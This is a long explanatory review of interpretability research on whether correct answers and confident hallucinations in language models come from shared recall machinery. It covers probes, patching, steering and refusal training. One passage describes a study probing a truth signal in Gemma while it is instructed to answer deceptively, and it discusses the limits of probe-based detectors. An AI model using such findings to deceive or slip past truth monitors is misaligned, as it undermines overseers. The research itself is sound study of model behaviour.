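# Do correct answers to new questions and confident false answers come from the same machinery in language models?

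## What is being compared, and how a model's insides are studied

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which it learns to do from a vast collection of documents. It can correctly answer questions whose answers appear nowhere in those documents, but it also gives false answers in the same fluent tone. If the same internal steps produce both, preventing the false answers may also make the model worse at giving correct ones.

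Researchers suspect some overlap because one association, such as that between a name and a city that often occur together in training text, can produce both a true sentence and a false one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two prompts. A model may complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The second completion is false because Obama was born in Honolulu. The paper counts the first as true, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and went to Chicago to work, later teaching law there. The example works if "studied" is replaced with "taught law".

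Simple facts like these have a subject (Obama), a relation (born in) and an answer (Honolulu). The false completion has the right subject and the right type of answer, a city. It is wrong because the association between Obama and Chicago outweighed the relation.

### Three kinds of question

For any particular model, questions come in three kinds. In the first, the answer is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model only has to recall it. In the second, the answer is not stored but follows from facts that are. Probably no document compares the birthplaces of Obama and Elvis Presley, but a model that has stored both birthplaces, Honolulu and Tupelo, and a little geography can work out that Obama's is further west. In the third, the model can neither recall the answer nor derive it. Cheang and colleagues give the example prompt "Brenda Johnston was born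 in the city of". A model may complete it with "Portland" even though it has no relevant knowledge about the name. The right response to this third kind of question is an abstention, meaning "I don't know" or an equivalent.

Extrapolation means combining or extending information in the training data to answer a question whose answer is not there. The Presley comparison is a true extrapolation, but many others are false. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of where false claims come from, traces errors back to models' training data and sorts them into three classes. In the first, the correct fact was in the data, but the model still got it wrong. In the second, the data contained an incorrect fact, or a correct one that misleads out of context. In the third, the data contained none of these, and the model over-generalized. An error can belong to more than one class because a large corpus may contain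 both news reports that place Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya.

So models also give false answers when the training data contained the truth, not only when asked about people like Brenda Johnston. The over-generalized errors matter most for this comparison because, internally, they might be ordinary extrapolation that happened to give a wrong answer.

### Hallucination and confabulation

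A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or has no support in the model's input or training. In this report, a confabulation is a hallucination that the model states with the same confidence as a correct answer. Confidence can mean wording without hedges such as "perhaps" or "I'm not sure", or the probability the model assigns to its answer, and the two don't always match.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, under identical instructions. By their definition, a model that always says Obama was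 born in Chicago is not confabulating, because the error is stable. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term in much the same way.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They define it as a confident error that persists through every rephrasing of the question, change of instruction and sampling setting they try. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", on the grounds that the knowledge was accessible all along. About ten paraphrases are enough to make the labels fairly stable. They also audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24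 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work.

Because of this disagreement, two papers can report very different success at catching "confabulations" without contradicting each other. A detector that samples a model repeatedly and looks for contradictions is well suited to the errors Farquhar and colleagues describe, but it will tend to miss errors that stay the same from sample to sample.

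### How a transformer produces the next token

The models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation in terms that most later work also uses.

Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a language model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Each layer then updates the vector at every token by adding another vector to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and the vector at one token after a given layer is a hidden state.

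Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. At the last token, "of", a head assigns a weight to each token up to that point, with the weights adding up to one. It takes the weighted average of the hidden states at those tokens, transforms that average and adds the result to the residual stream at "of". A head that puts most of its weight on "Obama" copies information about Obama to the position where the model must produce a city.

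MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its response. Ferrando and colleagues compare this to looking up a key in a memory and getting back a value. MLP layers seem to hold much of the information a model has stored about the world.

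After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state at the final token by an output matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

If "Honolulu" has a logit one point above "Chicago", it is about 2.7 times as probable. (Treat each city as a single token for simplicity.) Since every component only adds to the residual stream, the logits split into a sum as well:

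logits = (starting vector + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs) × output matrix

Researchers can therefore calculate how much a given head contributed directly to "Chicago" and to "Honolulu". The calculation leaves out indirect effects. An early MLP layer may contribute almost nothing to the final sum and still be essential, because a later head copies that layer's output.

No step in this procedure checks whether the answer is true. The softmax assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so the model can always produce a next token, whether or not it has stored anything relevant. It produces an abstention the same way as any other continuation, so something in the network must raise the logits of the tokens that begin "I don't know" above those of the tokens that begin a city's name.

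### Tools for reading hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. They usually measure its success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. A high AUROC on fresh examples shows that the hidden states contain a pattern that correlates with correctness, but not what that pattern is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorizing which words carry which label, which is why careful studies add control tasks, in which researchers give words random labels and check whether the probe learns those just as well.

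Sparse autoencoders, unlike probes, don't need labels in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, defines them as overcomplete dictionaries for neural activity, with more features than the hidden state has dimensions. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each hidden state from only a few active features, each a direction in the space of hidden states. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a name, such as "unfamiliar person". The method appeals to researchers because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, a problem that Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The problem may be smaller than people thought, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse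 a set of units as autoencoder features.

The list of features depends partly on the tool used to find them, which is a good reason not to treat them as the model's own vocabulary. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a critique of causal claims in the field, cites an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. The features' names are also human guesses, and finding that a feature is active during false answers does not show that it causes them.

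### Tools for intervening

Researchers use patching, ablation and steering to change the model's internal activity and observe the effect on its output, so these methods can support causal claims that probes and autoencoders alone cannot.

Patching replaces part of the activity in one run with the corresponding part from another. Suppose a researcher runs the birthplace prompt once for Obama and once for Presley, then copies the hidden state at "Presley" into the Obama run. If the answer changes from Honolulu to Tupelo, that hidden state carried the information that determined the answer. Lin and Liu list the assumptions behind this inference, including that the patch doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. They cite a case in which patching the supposedly correct direction changed the behavior as expected, but so did activating an unrelated direction in the same region.

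Ablation removes a component or a direction. If the output collapses, the model needed what was removed, at least for those prompts, although a crude removal can also break unrelated things. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed information about logical inference from language models and found their performance on an inference task mostly unaffected, even when the removed information was about the label the task asked for. Most likely, the models stored this information in several places and the removal missed some of them.

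Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. If this changes the behavior as intended, then adding the vector is enough to cause the change, but the model may ordinarily produce the same behavior through a different mechanism.

### Why a successful probe proves less than it seems to

A probe's ability to tell true answers from false ones is weak evidence that the model itself uses the information the probe reads. This weakens a common argument that such a probe shows the model has a truth signal, and that the model could therefore be made to act on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested the link between probing and use in BERT, an early language model, by deleting the information that a probe reads and measuring how much worse the model performed. How well the probe had worked did not correlate with how much the model needed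 the information.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a simple example of this in small models trained on nested brackets, which encoded three quantities but used only one. Probes could read how deep the nesting was, a distance between brackets, and which bracket was the latest still open. Deleting the depth and distance directions had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the latest open bracket destroyed it.

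Results are more mixed in a full-sized model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that reads truth from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, while the model judged statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. The study split the probe into autoencoder features and ranked them twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 of each list had 12 features in common, far more than chance but a small minority. Ablating shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Some of what the probe read therefore affected the model's answers, but most of its top features had little effect. Removing the effective features turned "True" into "False" far more often than the reverse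 and did not raise accuracy, so they do not simply control honesty.

A model can also use information that a probe has trouble detecting. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. It also found final-layer states from which a probe could read the count clearly, but which had no influence on the model's count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a signal is absent.

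Attempts to use detectors to control models' answers have had mixed results. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Li and colleagues that steers hidden states toward truth directions and improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Roy and colleagues steered seven models of up to 7 billion parameters along directions that their own probes had found, at six strengths each, and no hallucination became a correct answer. They suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that steering at one layer and one token may be too crude, but their data don't show which explanation is right. The test was also hard to pass, because steering toward truth in general can't supply an answer, such as "Honolulu", that a model never stored, and a switch to "I don't know" would have counted as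 a failure.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, did look for abstentions. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative, about real places and things and about invented ones such as "Norlandia". A probe separated real names from invented ones perfectly from the fifth layer on, but steering along the difference between their average hidden states made fabrication more common. Steering along a second detection direction, built from the output matrix, cut fabricated answers from about 70% to about 40%. The direction that produces refusals lay about 83 degrees from this second direction, close to a right angle. The model therefore had a clear internal signal that a name was unfamiliar, but that signal was only loosely connected to whether it answered.

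### What "same machinery" can mean

One claim is that the same components produce both kinds of answer. The heads and MLP layers that produce "Obama taught law in Chicago" would then also produce "Obama was born in Chicago", which patching and ablation can test. If so, switching those components off to stop the false sentence would also stop the true one. The two cases could still be distinguishable, because the same components can hold different values each time they run, just as a pocket calculator uses one circuit to add different numbers. If the hidden states differ between true and false answers, a detector could use that difference to make the model abstain, leaving recall unchanged.

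A different claim is that the hidden states for true and false answers look alike, whichever components produced them. Probes are the natural test, though a failed probe only rules out patterns of the kind it could learn at the layers tested. If the states really do coincide, no detector that reads them will work. Training the model to abstain would fail too, because abstention has to depend on some difference in the states. A fix would have to bring in outside information, such as from a search or a fact-checker.

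People also use "the same machinery" to mean that the same learning process produced both. In this sense, training on next-token prediction gave models both the ability to extrapolate and the tendency to make things up. That could be true even if the finished model has separate parts for each. Galeone and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B before and after instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found the angle between the detection and refusal directions virtually unchanged. The first phase of training had evidently produced two distinct directions by itself. If only the learning process is shared, engineers might be able to edit the finished model so that it stops inventing birthplaces but still recalls real ones. Changing the training instead, for example by penalizing every answer that goes beyond what the documents state, could harm both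 abilities.

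## Recalling a fact, and false answers produced by the same steps

The simplest way for a model to answer a question correctly is to recall a fact from its parameters. Researchers have built a fairly detailed account of how this works by studying correct answers. Later experiments tested whether the same steps also produce some false answers.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models recall facts, for example when they correctly complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). The team used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly.

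Recall begins at the last token of the subject's name, where the hidden state in the early layers comes to encode many facts about the subject, whichever one the prompt asks for. Geva and colleagues showed this by multiplying intermediate hidden states by the output matrix, as if they came from the final layer, and listing the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. MLP layers supply most of this information. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token cut the share of these words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

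Next, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. Attention heads, mostly in the upper layers, then use the relation to pick one attribute out of the subject's enriched hidden state and copy it to that last token. The evidence for this order comes from attention knockout, a method that stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several consecutive layers. Knocking out attention to the words outside the subject cut the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Knocking out attention to the subject cut it by up to 60% and had its largest effect in later layers than the first knockout did.

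Geva and colleagues also examined what the attention layers add to the last token's hidden state. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the highest-scoring token in the output of at least one attention layer matched the model's final output. The figure for MLP layers was 31.3%. The right token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention did more than pass on the top-ranked token. Giving the attention layers an early, unenriched version of the subject's hidden state reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%.

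Cheang and colleagues describe a similar process, in which early layers enrich the subject's hidden state, middle-layer attention carries the information to the last token, and upper layers extract the answer. In the original account, the last two steps are largely one operation.

For the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model's hidden state at "Obama" probably encodes Honolulu, Chicago, the presidency and many other associations by the middle layers. The model then has to use the relation "was born in the city of" to extract Honolulu. If it extracts Chicago instead, it gives a false answer even though every step of recall has run. Geva and colleagues could not test whether this happens because they left out every prompt that a model got wrong.

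Recall may also work differently in different model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, studied 17 models by adding noise to the subject until recall broke down, then restoring one component's original output to see how far the right answer recovered. Early MLP layers at the subject mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. One check conflicted with this finding, because cutting the early attention layers out of Qwen's restored run made little difference. The researchers attributed the conflict to the check not fully suppressing attention, and a stricter knockout supported their original finding. The four models they describe in most detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they tested each on 100 facts. The general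 outline, in which a model gathers information at the subject and then reads it out, seems likely to carry over to other models, but the exact role of each component may not.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 12,293 queries about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. They left out questions that can be answered at different levels of detail, such as with a city or a country, and questions whose answers a model can often guess from a name, such as citizenship. Their Obama example therefore illustrates the idea but was not part of the test. Two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed every query, always choosing the most probable token. Llama answered 29% of the queries correctly and Mistral 27%.

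For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention to the subject tokens and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. A large change meant that the answer had depended on the subject, while little change meant that the model would have produced much the same answer for any subject.

They measured the change by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Call the distribution before blocking P, the one after it Q, and their average M. Then

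JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum, over all tokens, of P(token) × log₂(P(token) ÷ M(token)). With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 90% as Obama's birthplace, and blocking attention to "Barack Obama" reduces this to 10%. To keep the sum short, treat all other tokens as one. The average distribution is then 50% and 50%, so KL(P, M) is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.53. KL(Q, M) is the same by symmetry, which makes the divergence 0.53. Now suppose the model gives "Portland" a probability of 10% as Brenda Johnston's birthplace, and blocking her name reduces it to 8%. The divergence is only about 0.001. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.)

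Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for the same model's correct answers. An error above it is an associated hallucination, a false answer that depends strongly on what the model has stored about the subject. An error below it is an unassociated hallucination. Llama produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral produced 1,284 and 7,655. Associated errors made up about 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

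### What the two kinds of error look like inside the model

The researchers corrupted hidden states at the subject and the last token, and blocked attention between them, a few layers at a time. The interventions that most disturbed correct answers also most disturbed associated errors, in the same layers. Unassociated errors changed much less. This fits the idea that associated errors come from ordinary recall that produces a false result.

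Hidden states at the subject support the same conclusion. Cheang and colleagues measured their norm, the length of the vector, which tends to be larger for names that appear often in training data. In Llama, the norms for associated errors were about the same as for correct answers in every layer, while those for unassociated errors dropped to about 95% of that level in layers 10 to 15. That gap is small, but a second measurement is consistent with it. The subject's hidden states lined up better with the strongest directions in the MLP weights for associated errors than for unassociated ones, which suggests that the model had learned more about the people in the associated errors.

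The researchers compared the last token's hidden states within each group using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was about 0.9 for every group in the early layers. By layer 25 in Llama, it had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. This is probably because information about a particular person pushes each hidden state in its own direction. When little of that information reaches the last token, the hidden states still mostly reflect the prompts' shared wording, such as "The name of the father of".

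Two groups can be equally spread out and still lie in different places, so Cheang and colleagues also measured how well the groups separate, using the silhouette coefficient. It approaches 1 when every point is much closer to its own group than to the other, and is near 0 when the groups overlap. In Llama, the coefficient was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated errors, and 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors.

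The output probabilities also differ. For correct answers and associated errors, the model concentrated its probability on a few tokens, giving a low-entropy distribution. For unassociated errors, it spread the probability over many possible names. So the model gives associated errors with about as much confidence as correct answers.

Associated errors are also more common in answers about famous people. The team split subjects into three bands by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular band, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular band, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Cheang and colleagues warn that associated errors may make up a substantial part of the errors users see, because people tend to ask about well-known subjects. But even in the most popular band, unassociated errors were more than twice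 as common as associated ones.

### Detecting the errors and training the model to refuse

If associated errors really do resemble correct answers internally, detectors should struggle with them. Cheang and colleagues tested three probes and two simpler signals, each time on a balanced set of correct and false answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama:

| Signal | Associated errors against correct answers | Unassociated errors against correct answers |
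|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well, but on associated errors the model's own probabilities were useless and the best probe was weak. At a standard threshold, the last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Mistral's last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. Sampling five answers to each question and checking whether they agreed did no better, scoring about 0.62 and 0.84.

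Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. This would explain why probes seemed to perform so well in earlier work. If most errors in a test are about people the model has stored little about, a probe that detects recall will seem to detect truth.

They also trained models to refuse. In one version, they trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, with the answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. In effect, the training did not teach the model to tell associated errors from correct answers.

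The training lost nearly three in ten correct answers, even though the probe had separated unassociated errors from correct answers far more cleanly. The hidden states contained enough information for the model to refuse most of the questions that led to unassociated errors while losing far fewer correct answers. Overlap between the states therefore can't explain all of the loss, and the training evidently made poor use of the information.

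In the other version, the researchers trained the model to refuse on 1,000 associated errors. It then refused only 33% of new associated cases and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues suggest that information about its own subject dominates each associated error, which leaves no common pattern to learn. That is plausible, but the training made only one pass through the data and updated only a small set of added parameters. Other kinds of refusal training may do better or worse.

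### How much the labeling rule builds in

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much they depended on attention to the subject, then found that associated errors depended on it more. They acknowledge that this result was expected, and they offer the experiments that corrupted hidden states at the subject and the last token as independent support.

The subject experiment is less independent of the labeling rule than it seems. Information at the subject's tokens can reach the last token only through attention, either directly or through tokens in between. Corrupting that information therefore interferes with much the same route that the labeling rule blocks, so a large effect from one makes a large effect from the other likely.

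The rule probably also contributes to the results for the last token. If blocking the subject greatly changes an answer, information about the subject must have been shaping the last token's hidden state, so different subjects should produce different states. A sharply peaked distribution can also change more than a flat one, so the rule tends to select confident errors. This helps explain why the answer's probability couldn't distinguish these errors from correct answers.

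Other measurements depend less on it. Wikipedia page views come from outside the model. The norms of the subject's hidden states, and their fit with the MLP weights, are properties of the subject's tokens and don't depend on how the last token uses those states. Both kinds of measurement support the claim that the model has learned more about the people in associated errors than about those in unassociated ones.

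The strongest evidence for the overlap comes from the probes. The labeling rule ensures that associated errors depend on the subject, but they could still differ from correct answers in other ways. If Llama's hidden states had contained a strong, easily read signal of truth, separate from the strength of recall, a probe trained on 1,000 examples of each kind should have found it. The highest probe score was only 0.69.

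That is still above 0.5, so the states are not identical, but the difference need not be a signal of truth. The threshold is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it, while every associated error lies above it. A probe could therefore score better than chance just by detecting how strongly an answer depends on the subject. Comparing associated errors only with correct answers that depend on the subject equally strongly would remove this advantage, but Cheang and colleagues don't report such a test.

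### Tests that sort errors in other ways

An experiment with invented people gives similar results without labels based on attention. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 profiles, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes. They linked surnames to attributes with an adjustable strength. At a strength of 0.9, the surname determined the attribute 90% of the time, and otherwise the attribute was random. They then trained small models on half the profiles and tested several detectors, including probes, on the models' answers.

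When surnames carried no information, some detectors worked well. As the link grew stronger, their performance fell sharply, and at 0.9 most of them failed. The same thing happened when the researchers taught the profiles to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text. Stronger links also made refusal training less effective in models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. With a link of 0.9, guessing from the surname would give the right answer for about nine in ten unfamiliar people, so the same association produces both the correct extrapolations and the false answers.

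Wang and colleagues support this with a proof about kernel regression, a much simpler kind of learner. In their setting, a learner that generalizes well also learns strong correlations and becomes confident about new cases that fit them, including cases where the correlation gives the wrong answer. A learner that only memorizes its training examples makes guesses that are easy to detect, but it can't generalize at all. How far the proof applies to language models is uncertain, because it relies on an approximation in which very large networks behave like kernel methods.

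The researchers then tested larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They had no direct measure of association, so they used the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention the things named in the question and those that mention the things named in the model's answer. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector got worse as the overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers could study only the output. These models rated their answers as more certain, and repeated them more consistently, when the overlap was greater. Shared articles only roughly indicate what a model has learned, but this measure is almost entirely different from Cheang and colleagues' rule and leads to much the same conclusion.

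Some detectors score well above 0.69, at least when all kinds of errors are grouped together. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, trained probes on 12 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On Llama-3-8B, an ordinary probe scored between 0.70 and 0.89 on four question sets, and an improved version scored between 0.79 and 0.94. These probes read the hidden states at the answer the model has produced, whereas Cheang and colleagues focused on the prompt.

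To find out what the probes relied on, Luo and colleagues blocked attention to the key words of the question. This reversed the probe's prediction for some answers and hardly affected it for others. In the second group, the prediction also changed little when the researchers removed the question entirely, so a probe can sometimes classify an answer from its text alone. Predictions that depended on the question were more common for popular subjects and for correct answers.

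This shows that probes can use more than one kind of evidence, but not that they can identify associated errors, because Luo and colleagues did not separate those from the easier unassociated ones. Their results for popular subjects also fit the recall explanation fairly well. A probe that responds to information flowing from the question to the answer may be detecting that the model is recalling something, which would be equally true when the model recalls the wrong thing.

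In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested confident errors more directly by asking three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to calculate figures from company filings. Wang called an answer confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers to one set of questions were wrong. Probes scored 0.68 to 0.77 on the confident answers, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal from each model's output. A probe that read the hidden state before the model began its answer achieved most of this advantage. Kim and colleagues compared 14 methods and likewise found that internal signals were more informative than output-based ones for errors that persist through every rephrasing.

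Hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about confident errors that the output does not. It is hard to say how much, because 0.5 may be the wrong baseline. In a smaller trial, Wang trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of one model, with random parameters, and it still scored about 0.63, because superficial features of the text, such as its wording, are related to a question's difficulty. The right baseline for Cheang and colleagues' short prompts could be higher or lower, and they report no comparable control, so their 0.69 might represent a modest signal of truth or hardly any.

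The financial results also concern a different kind of error from false recall, because the filing contains the numbers a model needs. The probes' advantage was largest when a model used the right numbers but applied the wrong operation or got a sign wrong. A probe that detects these errors won't necessarily detect that a model has recalled the wrong father for someone.

For recall, the evidence that correct answers and associated errors share components is stronger than the evidence that their hidden states are indistinguishable. Associated errors depend on the same layers and flow of information as correct answers, so switching those parts off would probably damage both. A detector might still tell the two apart, although nobody has shown one that works reliably on these errors.

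These findings come from a narrow range of tasks and models. Cheang and colleagues tested two models, both far smaller than today's leading ones, on completions a few words long about four kinds of personal fact. The models had no chance to reason before answering or to check an answer afterward, so errors that look like correct answers at the first token might become easier to detect later. The label "associated error" also does not show what else the model had stored. The model could have learned a great deal about a person but never the father's name, or it could have stored the right name too and still produced a wrong one.

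## Right answers present inside the model but not given

A model that names the wrong father for someone may still have stored the right name. It may have retrieved that name, at least in part, before a later step selected something else. If so, fixing that later step might correct the answer without disturbing the steps that retrieve facts. Researchers have found right answers inside models that were giving wrong ones, but how often they find them depends heavily on the test.

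### Reading answers out of the middle layers

Geva and colleagues read hidden states by multiplying them by the output matrix, as if they came from the final layer. This method, called the logit lens, shows how highly the right answer ranks after each layer when it is applied to the last token of the prompt. It can miss information that a middle layer holds in a different form from the final layer. The tuned lens reduces that problem by learning a separate translation for each layer.

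Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, used both lenses on facts that Llama-2-7B-chat answered correctly with one wording and wrongly with another. The correct answers showed that the model had evidently stored these facts. For example, it completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When asked directly about Barrow's field, it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

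With the logit lens, the right token ranked first at its best layer in 31% of failing runs and 78% of successful ones. So even when the model had stored a fact, it usually didn't extract it in the failing run. In some cases the right token rose in the middle layers and then fell again. In a sample of about 200 failures, just over half named a wrong entity, and the rest were evasive or irrelevant rather than false.

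Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, classified errors by the stage at which recall failed. They applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the right answer never ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary there, they called the error an enrichment failure, meaning that the model had not gathered the fact. Otherwise they called it an extraction failure. Extraction failures made up 78% of errors in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J.

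The threshold is loose because the top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and a common answer such as a country could rank that high even if the model had stored little about the subject. The 78% probably overstates how often the right answer was available. In extraction failures, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, much as in associated hallucinations.

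### Why the right token ranks too low

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a test that a model can't pass just by knowing what type of answer is needed. They asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 short factual questions each, and the models answered 14% to 28% correctly. For each question a model failed, they checked whether the first token of the right answer scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. For a question about someone's birthplace, the other answers would be other people's birthplaces.

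The right token passed in 23% to 42% of failures with the logit lens, 33% to 43% with the tuned lens, and 27% to 31% with a trained probe, depending on the model. A control probe trained on random labels gave 10% to 15%, about the rate expected by chance against eight rivals. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

In a sizeable minority of failures, the model therefore seems to contain some information that favors the right answer. The right answer may still never have ranked first, because the eight rivals did not necessarily include the wrong answer that the model eventually gave. Part of the trained probe's advantage over the control could also come from learning which answers are common for each relation, which requires no information about the particular subject.

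What the model outputs depends on the margin at the final layer:

margin = logit of the right token − highest logit of any other token

If Honolulu has a logit of 14 and Chicago 16, the margin is −2 and Chicago is about 7.4 times as probable. Each token has its own direction in the output matrix, and its logit is proportional to how far the final hidden state extends along that direction. Ruscio and Thompson changed only how far the state extended along the right token's direction, setting it to the median for the model's own correct answers. The right token then came first in 83% to 92% of failures. Moving the hidden state equally far in a random direction put it first in less than 1%. Setting the competitor to its typical level in successful runs put the right token first in only 3% to 8%, which suggests that the right token's score was unusually low rather than the competitor's unusually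 high.

The edit supplies the right answer, so it could work even if the model had never stored the fact. It worked somewhat less often on failures where the logit lens had detected the right token than on comparable failures where the lens had not. Ruscio and Thompson therefore treat the result as evidence of what is enough to change the model's choice, not of what caused the error.

A bias toward common tokens may explain some of the weakness. The researchers averaged the final hidden states over all questions and found that this average alone favored the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures. Its scores also tended to be higher for common tokens. But removing the direction associated with frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of failures.

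A model may also split its probability between several ways of writing the right answer. In an invented example, it gives 25% to "Honolulu", 20% to "Hawaii's capital" and 30% to "Chicago", so it outputs "Chicago" even though the right city is more probable overall. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that these errors differed from comparable correct answers in how the models distributed probability over such variants. Among instruction-tuned models, errors with a non-trivial probability on the right answer were more common in larger models.

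### Moving activity from a successful prompt to a failing one

Ruscio and Thompson's best evidence about where failures begin comes from asking the same question in different formats, such as "Question: … Answer:" and "Q: … A:". They found questions that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, at the start of the last quarter of the layers. The right token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of the failing runs. When the copied hidden state came from a successful run on a different question, the right token ranked first in only 0% to 12%.

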